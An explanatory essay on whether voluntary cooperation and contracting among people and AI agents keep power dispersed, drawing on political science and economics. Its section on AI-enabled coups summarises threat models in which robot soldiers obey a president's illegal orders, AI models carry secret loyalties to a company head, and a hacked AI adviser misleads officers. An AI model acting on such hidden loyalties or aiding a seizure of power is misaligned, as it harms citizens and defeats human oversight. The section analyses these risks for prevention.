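# Does more cooperation among people and AI systems keep power from concentrating?

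## The claim and what its terms mean

Power concentration is a rise in the share of power over others that one actor or a small group holds. A general concentrates power by dissolving parliament, and a company does so on a smaller scale by buying its last competitor. AI policy researchers increasingly worry that AI will make power easier to concentrate. Some writers argue that cooperation offers protection, because the more people and AI systems deal with each other by voluntary agreement and contract, the harder it becomes for anyone to gain control over everyone else. Others reply that the strongest actors can cooperate too, and that making agreements easier to reach may help them most.

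Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson make the claim in their book *Gaming the Future*, published online in 2022 through the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies. Duettmann published a shorter, revised version in 2024 and 2025. In *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, McCluskey (2022) objected that Duettmann, Miller and Peterson were very optimistic about how cooperative AI systems would be.

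### The argument of *Gaming the Future*

People have never agreed on what a good future looks like, and Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, expects that artificial minds may want things very alien to humans. She therefore proposes consent as a rule that people can follow without first agreeing on values. People tend to consent only to what they expect to benefit from, so a voluntary deal normally leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. She calls such a deal Pareto-preferred, a term from economics. She thinks that, as a rule of thumb, enough of these deals move a civilisation in directions that benefit its members without harming them.

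Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, uses a comparison to borders to explain why someone strong enough to ignore the rule of consent would still obey it. Two armies that want to stop fighting need a line that each expects the other to accept, and a river will do, even if it is neither side's first choice. Such a line is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. In Duettmann's view, consent is becoming a Schelling point for civilisation as a whole. An actor who could gain by force today has to weigh that gain against the precedent it would set, because weaker norms let everyone else cheat too. If the shared expectation breaks down, the parties can slide into a Hobbesian trap, where each attacks because it expects the other to.

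This reasoning holds only for an actor who has something to fear from the others. Duettmann acknowledges that a single dominant actor can break the rule without feedback. She wants a self-correcting multipolar world, in which several actors hold substantial power and none can dominate the rest. Her model is the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, under which any injured party could call on guarantor powers. She thinks that when one actor starts to look threatening, the others should combine against it early.

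Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players*, the original book's chapter on AI, extends the argument to AI systems. It argues against building one supreme system and giving it the right values. Nobody knows how to specify those values, it says, and the attempt would be dangerous long before it succeeded, because a nuclear-armed state that believed a rival was about to take over the world would have a reason to strike first. The chapter proposes instead to admit many AI systems into the web of requests, trades and institutions that already connects people. Each system would be a small player that needed the others' services, and the others together would hold it in check. An AI system may want more resources or want to go on existing, but the chapter argues that such drives are harmless where voluntary cooperation is the only way to satisfy them. It concludes that in a voluntary and multipolar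 world, "we need not worry about their goal structure". This very strong claim depends entirely on the world being both voluntary and multipolar.

AI can also be a tool for cooperation. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which lists projects the Foresight Institute would like to fund, describes personal AI assistants that find partners, negotiate terms and make promises binding. It says a society that could organise itself this way, without a central broker, could in time create "powerful compensating dynamics against the centralization of power". This is the most direct statement of the causal claim in this literature.

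Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes a related claim in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He argues that if everyone had an AI system as a personal advocate, people could negotiate directly to settle many conflicts that governments now handle with rules, such as those over noise, traffic or building plans. Under his proposal, the state would still enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic acts.

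### Voluntary dealings, contracts and cooperation

An interaction is voluntary if each party could have refused it without the other harming them for refusing. Duettmann's *1. Meet the Players* expresses the same idea in terms of rights, saying that a right to cooperate means little without a right not to cooperate.

The definition is broader than everyday usage. Suppose a man owns the only well in a desert and sells water at a ruinous price. The sale is voluntary because he does nothing to a traveller who walks away, even though the traveller will suffer from thirst. The traveller lacks a decent outside option, which is what a party gets if it leaves the deal. Even if every deal in a world were voluntary, many people could still lack a decent outside option.

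Whether a refusal brings harm also depends on who held which rights beforehand. Krier asks whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. A neighbour who will stop drumming for a fee is selling something in the first case and extorting money in the second. Krier leaves the choice between these rights to existing law and democratic politics. Bargaining cannot settle it, because the rights must be settled before bargaining can start.

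A contract is an agreement with stated terms that some mechanism enforces, such as a court, a reputation or a program. *Meet the Players* uses a story to show why enforcement is necessary. Bob would like to pay an anonymous seller, Alice, 10 shekels for a gourd. Once Alice has the money, she has no reason to hand over the gourd. Bob expects this, so he never pays, and both miss a trade they wanted. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. If Bob can lock his shekels in an escrow that pays out only when Alice proves delivery, the trade goes ahead.

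Escrow also has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating terms, and monitoring and enforcing the agreement. Much of the hope in this literature rests on AI agents, which are AI systems that search, negotiate or act on behalf of a person or organisation. In the Foresight Institute chapter's example, Alice instructs her agent to release her half of a project as soon as Bob's half arrives, provided it arrives by Friday, and Bob's agent has a matching instruction. Each side can read the code of the other's agent, so neither has to trust the other's word.

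In this claim, cooperation means that parties act for mutual benefit even though each might gain by holding back. It is easily confused with several related ideas.

Coordination requires only that people match their choices. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the left, and none of them would gain by switching to the right.

Collusion is cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it. When cement makers agree on a high price and stick to it, they are cooperating, and builders pay more for cement. The cement makers deal with each other voluntarily, and the builders buy voluntarily too. The definition of voluntary interaction doesn't rule out collusion, so a world with more cooperation may also have more collusion.

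Decentralisation depends on who makes decisions, not on how much people cooperate. A thousand villages that each maintain their own well and never trade are decentralised but barely cooperate, while thousands of workers in a shipyard can cooperate under one manager.

Equality is a separate matter, since a deal can benefit everyone and still be very unequal. In the ultimatum game, which economists have run many times, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Duettmann notes that a proposer who keeps almost everything still offers a Pareto-preferred deal, since the other player gains a little. People often reject such offers as unfair. She counts this as a limit on what humans can achieve by cooperating, though one could equally read it as a human defence against such deals.

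### Power and its concentration

"Power" can mean power to do something or power over others. Power to do something is ability. Villagers who build a bridge can cross the river, and nobody has to obey them. Power over others is the ability to get one's way against their resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others", and take the second half from the sociologist Max Weber. Cooperation nearly always adds to people's power to do things. The claim is about power over others, and greater ability does not determine how that will change. For example, better software can help a police force find lost children faster, but it can also help the force find dissidents faster.

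The historical sociologist Michael Mann traces social power to four sources. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from control of production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from the state's regulation of a territory. Stead and Hobbs use nearly the same list. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people and entrench the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The distinction between sources matters here because voluntary trade bears most directly on economic power, and a country whose economic power is spread evenly across many companies can still have a single army.

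Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the actors' shares. For shares s₁ to sₙ, this gives H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². H ranges from close to 0, when many actors each hold a tiny share, to 1, when one actor holds everything. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of actors, meaning the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same H.

| Distribution | Sum of squares | Effective number | Largest share |
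|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actors with 10% each | 0.10 | 10 | 10% |
| The same ten, five of whom act as one | 0.30 | about 3.3 | 50% |
| Three actors with a third each | 0.333 | 3 | 33% |
| One actor with 55%, nine with 5% each | 0.325 | about 3.1 | 55% |

The last row still has ten actors, but their effective number is just over three. In the second row, collusion cuts the effective number by two thirds even though every actor's share stays the same. Anyone who computes the figure must therefore first decide who counts as a separate actor, which may be hard in a world full of AI agents.

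The last two rows have almost the same index, but they differ in whether the other actors can restrain the largest, which Duettmann's argument depends on. Among three equal actors, any two can outweigh the third, while the actor with 55% outweighs all nine others combined. So it's worth looking at the largest share as well as the index.

Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. That puts the effective number of sellers between 1.39 and 1.45, however the other firms split the remainder. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so the effective number of holders must be below seven. These are market shares, which don't measure how far people obey a company, and nobody has a common unit for adding them to shares of armies, votes or belief.

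### Six premises

The six premises below are a reconstruction of what must be true, in the claim's various versions, for more cooperation to keep power from concentrating. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson do not present their case as a list of premises.

1. Power over people depends on cooperation that they can withhold. A ruler needs soldiers who will march and clerks who will file, a dependence that AI-enabled coups would remove.

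2. Cheaper contracts reduce the need for large organisations. Duettmann observes that a company can hardly bind itself not to cancel an internal project, so employees of several companies sometimes hold a project together by contract instead. If such contracts cost next to nothing, people would have less reason to gather under one management.

3. Voluntary trades spread gains. Each party must expect to get something, or it would refuse. The premise has to mean more than this, however. The gains must land widely enough that no one's share of wealth keeps climbing from trade to trade.

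4. Cheap coordination lets the many resist the few. Large, scattered groups rarely act together, because organising them costs too much; Krier's bargaining coalitions of AI agents are meant to change that.

5. Many AI systems will check one another. The Foresight Institute chapter quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thought it far more likely that a great many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor than that one system would become a billion times more powerful than anything else. The premise assumes that the many do not side with the bad actor.

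6. People can enforce contracts without an enforcer who dominates them. The book's authors put much of their hope in programs that carry out an agreement's terms by themselves, a field in which the Foresight Institute counts Miller as a pioneer. Krier relies on courts and the state behind them.

Some of the premises matter more than others. Even if the second failed and giant companies remained, a society could still resist a takeover as long as staff, customers and rivals could refuse to go along. The sixth is harder to do without, because if only one body can enforce promises, every new contract adds to the number of people who depend on that body. The fourth depends on the first, at least where resistance takes the form of refusal. Ten thousand people who can organise a boycott in a second achieve little if nobody needs what they are withholding.

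### Which way causation runs

The claim is that voluntary interaction keeps power dispersed. The book also argues the converse, that dispersed power keeps interaction voluntary. The Foresight Institute chapter warns that if one entity grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger, "the Schelling Point of ...". Miller, in *1. Foreword*, calls centralised power incompatible with a voluntary framework. Dispersed power is therefore partly a condition for voluntary interaction as well as a result of it.

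That makes the claim a modest one. It describes how a world that already has many powers of moderate size might stay that way, and it offers very little assurance if one of them has already pulled far ahead. Duettmann herself writes that no law guarantees the good outcome and that a winner-takes-all race is possible.

Miller's own example suggests that free choices can also concentrate power in one actor. Email was once decentralised, and several projects were working to add encryption to it. Then people freely chose Gmail because it was convenient and Google seemed trustworthy. By Miller's count, it grew from 2 million users in 2004 to 1.5 billion. Google ended up with the readable correspondence of over a billion people, and the US government used secret orders to demand some of it. Miller expects such episodes to correct themselves, because decentralised competitors gain an advantage once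 people notice that a central store is being abused, but in his account of Gmail this has not yet happened. He also thinks the battle for decentralisation can be lost permanently but never decisively won, which is a good reason not to rely on corrections that arrive late.

This makes the claim harder to test. Suppose a scholar finds that countries with reliable contracts also have widely dispersed power. The contracts may have dispersed the power, or power may have been dispersed first, with contracts becoming reliable because no ruler was strong enough to override them. A third factor, such as a wealthy merchant class, may have produced both. The correlation is equally consistent with all three explanations.

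Better evidence would come from cases in which an outside change, such as a new technology, made contracts easier to make, and in which we can compare who held power before and after. The starting distribution of power also matters. Easier contracting might help ten equal actors keep each other in check, but it might also help an actor with 55% buy the loyalty of the other nine one at a time. A study that averaged over both situations could find no effect because the two opposite effects cancelled out.

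## Why rulers have needed other people's cooperation

No ruler can personally collect the taxes, guard the prisons and patrol the streets. Other people must do that work, and they can stop. The first premise is that this dependence limits how much power anyone can gather. The argument is almost five centuries old, and political scientists have since tested parts of it by studying governments, coups and protest movements.

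### Obedience as the source of power

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, Étienne de la Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He pointed to a chain of people who profit from the tyranny. Five or six confidants share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more get provinces or finances to run. By the end of the chain, millions have some stake. La Boétie didn't think guards explained the obedience, since by his reckoning the Roman emperors' own archers killed more of them than their guards saved.

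Every link in this chain is a form of cooperation. The six serve the tyrant because he rewards them, and he rewards them because he needs their service, though no court enforces the bargain. It is collusion because people outside the chain are harmed. People can bring a tyrant down by withdrawing their help, but that help also made him powerful. De la Boétie's account therefore supports the premise that rulers need other people's cooperation, but gives little support to the hope that cooperation as such protects liberty.

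Two centuries later, David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed are always stronger than their governors. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who guarded him, through their own opinions about whom to serve and why. Hume didn't think he could lead them through fear, because a tyrant can frighten a nation only if others carry out his threats; "as a single man, his bodily force can reach but a small way". Every ruler Hume could have known about depended on other people in this way, but a ruler with an army of obedient machines would not.

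The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the argument into a theory of protest. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills, their habits of obedience, material resources, and punishments. Other people supply all six, even punishments, which need police willing to inflict them. Sharp argues that if enough workers, clerks and soldiers refuse to cooperate for long enough, the ruler becomes an ordinary person.

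Sharp attaches three conditions to this. People have to refuse together, through unions, churches, towns or other bodies that can act independently. Otherwise the ruler will deal with them one by one. They have to keep refusing under repression. And the ruler has to need what they withhold. For example, a miners' strike can cripple a government that depends on coal but has little effect on one funded by foreign aid.

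Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that a society does not divide neatly into rulers and subjects. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both a superior and subordinates. Workers differ in pay, status and ethnicity, and many benefit from the system that exploits them. The staff of a factory could in principle walk out and start their own, but police would evict them from any land they didn't own, and the old employer would hire replacements. Martin adds that technology matters, because a community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to hold out. A ruler's power therefore depends on more than consent. People who refuse to cooperate have leverage if they can survive without the ruler and the ruler can't easily replace them.

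### How many supporters a ruler needs

The selectorate model makes the argument more precise by specifying how many people a leader must keep happy. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe a political system by two numbers. The selectorate, S, is the pool of people from whom a leader can draw supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the number of them the leader needs to stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that a directly elected president needs about half the selectorate. A prime minister in a British-style parliament can manage with about a quarter, by winning half the voters in half the districts. A military junta may need only a few senior officers.

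Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which only supporters receive, or with public goods, such as clean water, which everyone receives. Suppose a leader has 1 million coins, which she can hand out to her supporters or spend on a water system worth ten coins to each resident. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them 100,000 coins, far more than the water system is worth to them. If she needs 500,000 supporters, she can give each of them only two coins, so the water system is a much better way to win their support. Leaders who need few supporters therefore rely on private goods, and leaders who need many provide more public goods, even if both are equally kind.

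A small coalition also makes supporters loyal. A challenger can promise them more money today, but once he is in power he may replace them with people he prefers. The current leader has already chosen her favourites, so they can expect the favours to continue. A simplified version of the model, with private rewards only, shows how much this is worth to her. Let R be yearly revenue, g the yearly payment to each supporter, and δ the value of a coin next year compared with a coin today. Staying loyal is worth g/(1 − δ) in total. A challenger can offer each defector at most R/W in the first year, and after that a defector has a chance of roughly W/S of remaining in the coalition. Supporters stay loyal if:

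g/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × δg/(1 − δ)

Rearranging this gives the share of revenue that the leader must pay out:

Wg/R ≥ (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

With δ = 0.9, ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000, the leader has to pay out only about 10% of her revenue. If the selectorate shrinks to 20 people, a defector has an even chance of keeping a place under the challenger, and the leader has to pay out about 18%. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore conclude that leaders prefer a small coalition drawn from a large pool, while coalition members prefer a small pool. Citizens outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want the coalition to grow.

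The statistical evidence for the model is weaker than its logic. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested the model in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), but *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found a serious error in their method. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size or something else about democracy explains how they treat their citizens. The book's method attributed any effect that coalition size shared with democracy to coalition size alone. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of the 70 results they rechecked either lost statistical significance or changed direction. The book had found that larger coalitions went with higher government spending, but the corrected analysis found the opposite. The book also linked the largest coalitions to almost 13.5 extra years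 of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone considered more than four times too high.

The correction matters for predicting the effects of automation. If leaders serve citizens because they need many supporters, replacing those supporters with machines would remove leaders' reason to serve them. But elections, courts and a free press might continue to protect people whose work nobody needs, if these institutions matter independently of that need for supporters. The corrected data don't settle which explanation is right, and elections also depend on someone being willing to enforce the result.

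### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

Soldiers' refusal matters most in a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly try to side with whoever they expect to win, rather than the leader they prefer. He drew on interviews with participants in coup attempts in Ghana and on data about attempts worldwide. He describes a coup as a coordination game in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, because officers dread both fighting other units of their own army and ending up on the losing side.

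A small example shows how little an officer's own loyalty may count. Suppose being on the winning side is worth 1 to him and being on the losing side is worth −1. He likes the government, so standing by it is worth an extra 0.2 whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth 2p − 1, and standing by the government is worth 1.2 − 2p. He therefore joins if he thinks the coup's chances are slightly better than even (p above 0.55), although he would prefer it to fail.

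Plotters try to seize broadcasting stations because a confident announcement that the army has taken over can become true if enough officers believe that the others believe it. Governments can also use broadcasts to stop a coup. In February 1981, rebels held the Spanish parliament at gunpoint while commanders around the country waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the army to uphold the constitution, and the coup collapsed within hours.

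Singh's account suggests that soldiers are a more fragile check on power than one would expect from their numbers. A plotter needs only a few units that will act and enough uncertainty to keep the rest in their barracks. But he still needs those few, and he has to worry about what the rest will do.

### What happens when people refuse

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested Sharp's claims in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Campaigns that relied mainly on nonviolent methods succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think higher participation explains most of the difference. More people are willing to join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied movement is more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours,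 which makes the soldiers hesitate to shoot.

However, organisers may choose peaceful protest where the government is already weak and take up arms where nothing else seems possible. That would produce a gap in success rates even if the methods were equally effective. Still, unarmed people have often defeated governments that had far more weapons, which is hard to explain if power rests on weapons alone.

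Their success rate has since fallen. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8%. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had dropped from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and movements had come to rely more on marches than on strikes. Governments had also learned to divide and outlast them. Sharp's theory would predict some of this, because a march shows that people are angry without depriving the ruler of anything he needs. Digital tools made it much easier to gather a crowd over the same years, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep the success rate from falling.

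### Rulers who live on oil

Oil offers a natural test of the premise, since a government that sells oil can pay its soldiers without taxing many workers. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's analysis of the selectorate model, free assembly, open media and good communications help people organise a revolt, but also help them trade and produce. Suppressing these activities therefore reduces a ruler's tax revenue. A ruler who lives on oil or foreign aid loses very little this way, so repression becomes the cheaper response to unrest.

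In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere, after accounting for factors such as income. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, because they thought researchers who compared countries might mistake old differences between them for effects of oil. They found that countries that came to rely more on oil and minerals did not generally become more dictatorial, and if anything became less so.

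Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that, in Haber and Menaldo's data, oil became an obstacle to democratic transitions only after governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Afterwards, governments took it. This explanation fits the selectorate model, but it came after the contrary result, so it deserves less credit than a prediction would. It also suggests that wealth produced with little labour harms democracy mainly when it flows to the ruler. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

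### What changes when AI does the work

An oil-rich ruler can do without many taxpayers, but he still needs soldiers, police and clerks. Advanced AI could remove that need too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could then seize power, even in an established democracy.

A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The president insists that they follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president but don't specify which takes priority, and when he gives an illegal order, some of them obey. Replacing only part of the military could be enough for a coup, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters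 kept everyone else from intervening.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might instruct the systems that build the company's next model to make it loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, a military could buy one of those successors without knowing it was loyal to him.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Forethought imagines officers hacking an AI adviser that most of the military uses, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. In Singh's terms, the plotters would control the signal each officer uses to guess what the others will do.

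All three routes require systems far more capable than those available when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to put them in important positions. If that happens, the selectorate model no longer applies in the usual way. A leader has to reward human supporters because a challenger might offer them more. A challenger cannot win over an AI system that obeys only the leader, so she doesn't have to match rival offers to keep its support.

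Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison with oil to the whole economy in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments and companies invest in people's education and health partly because productive people make them richer. If AI does most of the work, this incentive fades, and powerful actors will do better by investing in AI. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, makes a similar argument about taxes in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. If AI companies supply most of a government's revenue, the government has less reason of its own to care whether citizens prosper. Workers would lose bargaining power over their wages, and strikes would lose their effect because nobody would need the strikers' labor.

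80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may never become capable enough to replace most workers. If it does, competition between developers could still give ordinary people access to excellent systems, and voters, courts and the media could redistribute the gains while they still can. Most people with power would lose out if one small group took control, so they have a reason to resist. AI systems also need chips, electricity and repairs. Until machines can provide these, engineers and power-plant workers could refuse to keep the systems running, so for a time some workers would still have leverage, though fewer than before.

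These arguments concern how much cooperation people could still withhold, which is different from how much takes place. For example, a tax office might replace 1,000 clerks, who handle a million cases a year, with AI agents that handle a hundred million, including refunds, queries and payment plans that both sides are happy with. Cooperative interactions would increase a hundredfold. But if the president ordered the office to ruin his opponents, only the few people who control the agents' instructions could refuse, delay or tell a journalist, whereas previously 1,000 clerks could have done so.

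A ruler who depends on many people has to keep them willing to cooperate. He doesn't face that limit if he can rely instead on AI systems that cannot or will not refuse him, however many deals those systems make on his behalf. The total amount of cooperation in a society can therefore grow while most people's leverage shrinks. This is a serious problem for the claim that more cooperation keeps power from concentrating, if cooperation is measured by counting voluntary interactions regardless of whose refusal would matter.

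### Machines that refuse

One response, which Forethought recommends, is for developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. A robot soldier would then refuse an illegal order, as a conscientious human soldier might.

Copying makes such refusals less independent. Suppose each human soldier has a 1% chance of refusing an unlawful order, whatever the others do. Among 1,000 soldiers, about ten will refuse, and the others will see them do it. A thousand copies of one AI model have the same training, so in the same situation they will tend to obey or refuse together. If the training is good, this is an improvement on a human army, because the copies don't have to guess whether the others will refuse too. But if the training is bad or someone has tampered with the model, none of the copies will refuse. Forethought therefore wants militaries to buy from several independent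 providers that use AI from different developers, since a single compromised model could otherwise corrupt them all.

The law may also be unclear when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally, and an AI system would have to decide whom to believe. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. Forethought gives the example of inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, which developers would have to prohibit separately.

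Another response is to keep several people in the chain of command. Forethought suggests that different officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, or that a large group could act only after several senior officials approve, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Under either arrangement, a would-be dictator would again need other people's cooperation. But if only five officials have to agree, they form a small winning coalition, and under the selectorate model a leader could win them over with private favours. Requiring several approvals works better if the officials answer to different people and would lose something by giving in.

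Forethought also proposes giving more than one branch of government access to powerful AI. If only the executive has AI that excels at legal strategy, the legislature may not notice what the executive is doing until it is too late. Forethought would share general strategic abilities widely, ideally with the public. It would restrict access to military abilities and have several government bodies oversee them. Wider access makes a coup harder, but for the most dangerous abilities it also raises the risk of misuse by terrorists or foreign states.

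A determined leader could try to remove any of these protections. Forethought replies that one side cannot change some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract with an AI supplier, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Both replies depend on the protections being in place before AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. While they are still needed, soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse to build or deploy systems that lack these protections.

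## Cheaper contracts and the size of organisations

The second premise is that cheaper contracts, such as those AI agents might negotiate, would reduce the need for large organisations. A large company gives its managers power over many people, most of whom accepted that power by signing an employment contract. If people could get the same work done by dealing with each other directly, fewer of them would need a boss. Researchers made a similar prediction about computers in the 1980s, so we can check the premise against what happened afterwards.

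### Why firms exist

Prices can coordinate a great deal of work with nobody in charge. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why so much work still happens inside companies, where a worker changes departments because a manager orders it, not because the other department pays better. Work could be organised without a manager's orders. In the Lancashire cotton industry, for example, a weaver could rent power and floor space and get looms and yarn on credit.

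His answer was that using the market costs something, because a buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A buyer who needs help over a long period also can't say in advance exactly what he will want done. An employment contract deals with both problems. The worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow orders within certain limits, and the employer fills in the details later. Leaving the details open saves many negotiations, but it also gives the employer power over the worker, who can refuse an order mainly by being willing to quit.

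Managing people has costs too, which is why a single company doesn't run the whole economy. As a firm takes on more work, of more kinds and in more places, each extra job becomes harder to organise and managers make more mistakes. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market or leaving it to another firm. Laws can change that point. A sales tax, for instance, encourages firms to grow because it applies to deals between firms but not to the same work inside one firm.

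### Which cost falls faster

New technology can lower both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm. Coase thought the telephone would help managers run larger firms over longer distances, but he added in a footnote that it would make firms smaller if it cut the first cost by more than the second.

Suppose a furniture maker has ten jobs to get done, from sawing to bookkeeping, and the work itself costs the same whether employees or contractors do it. Hiring a contractor for a job costs her another $65 in searching, haggling and checking. Because her attention is limited, each additional job she keeps in-house costs more to manage, with the first costing $10, the second $20, and so on. She keeps six jobs in-house, because managing the sixth costs $60 and managing a seventh would cost $70. New software could change these costs in several ways.

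| What changes | Cost of each market deal | Cost of managing the nth job | Jobs kept in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $65 | $10 × n | 6 |
| Market deals get cheaper | $25 | $10 × n | 2 |
| Management gets cheaper | $65 | $5 × n | 10 |
| Both costs halve | $32.50 | $5 × n | 6 |
| Both fall, management by more | $25 | $2 × n | 10 |

If the cost of contracting work out and the cost of managing it inside the firm both halve, the owner saves money on every job but the firm stays the same size, because its size depends only on the ratio between the two costs. Evidence that AI agents will make contracts very cheap is therefore not enough to show that firms will shrink, because the same agents might also write work schedules, check quality and chase late deliveries inside a firm.

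Smaller firms also do not guarantee that power is dispersed. When the furniture maker keeps only two jobs in-house, she might buy the other eight from eight local craftsmen or from one giant contractor that serves every furniture maker in the country. In the second case, the average firm shrinks while more and more people depend on the contractor.

### The forecast of 1987

*Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (Malone, Yates and Benjamin, 1987) predicted that information technology would shift economic activity from firms towards markets by making coordination cheaper. Computers would also help managers inside firms, but buying from an outside supplier usually takes more coordination, so it would benefit more. The supplier can often produce at lower cost because it serves many customers. Suppose a part costs $100 to make in-house plus $20 to manage, and $80 to buy plus $50 to arrange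 the purchase. Making it is cheaper, at $120 against $130. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs $110 and buying it costs $105, so buying becomes cheaper even though both coordination costs fell by the same proportion.

Early evidence supported the forecast. Erik Brynjolfsson, Malone and two colleagues tested it in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), using data on American industries. When an industry invested more in information technology, the average size of its firms tended to fall afterwards, on measures that included employees per firm. But a comparison of industries can't rule out other causes. Foreign competition, for example, might lead an industry both to buy computers and to lay off staff.

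Later evidence pointed the other way. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census from 1982 to 2012 and found that the largest firms' share of sales had risen in all six broad sectors they studied. They call the leaders superstar firms, which are so productive that they need relatively few workers for their sales. One explanation they consider is that customers have become better at comparing products, so they switch to the best seller. If that is right, lower search costs, which are among the transaction costs that AI agents would reduce, helped to concentrate the market.

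Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) report in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that the combined share of an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points across the US private sector since the late 1990s. In retail, it rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

The two sets of findings can both be true, because they measure size differently. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found in 2023 that firms which invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales, not headcount. A company can even sell more while employing fewer people. This is worrying for the concentration of power, because customers and suppliers depend on the company more, while fewer employees can refuse to go along with what it does.

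Economists also dispute how much concentration has risen. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter argued in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that it had fallen in local markets while rising nationally. A chain that opens a shop in a new town gains national share but gives the town's shoppers another choice. Mary Amiti and Sebastian Heise, in *U.S. Market Concentration and Import Competition* (2021), added foreign firms' sales to the figures for American manufacturing and found that concentration had been roughly stable.

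Local market shares are better for judging a shop's power to overcharge its customers, while national shares are better for judging a company's power to get what it wants from the national government. By national share, retail has become much more concentrated. The 1987 forecast may have been right about smaller workforces, but it was a poor predictor of which companies would end up with the sales.

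### Agents against platforms

Unlike earlier computers, AI agents could do the bargaining themselves. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that agents might very cheaply do most of the work that creates transaction costs. They expect this to change which work companies do themselves and which they buy, but they don't predict that companies will shrink.

They focus mainly on consumers. Platforms such as Airbnb and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, grew large by helping people find each other. An AI agent that can compare thousands of offers and negotiate with many sellers at once could do some of this matching directly for its user. It would also be harder to sway with advertising, and it could spot phone contracts that profit from customers who misjudge how much they will call.

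Much depends on who controls the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent the user brings from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The user's own agent can carry her preferences between sites and choose the best offer anywhere. The platform's agent has better data about that platform and takes less effort to set up, but it may steer her towards products that earn the platform more and may never look at a competitor's site.

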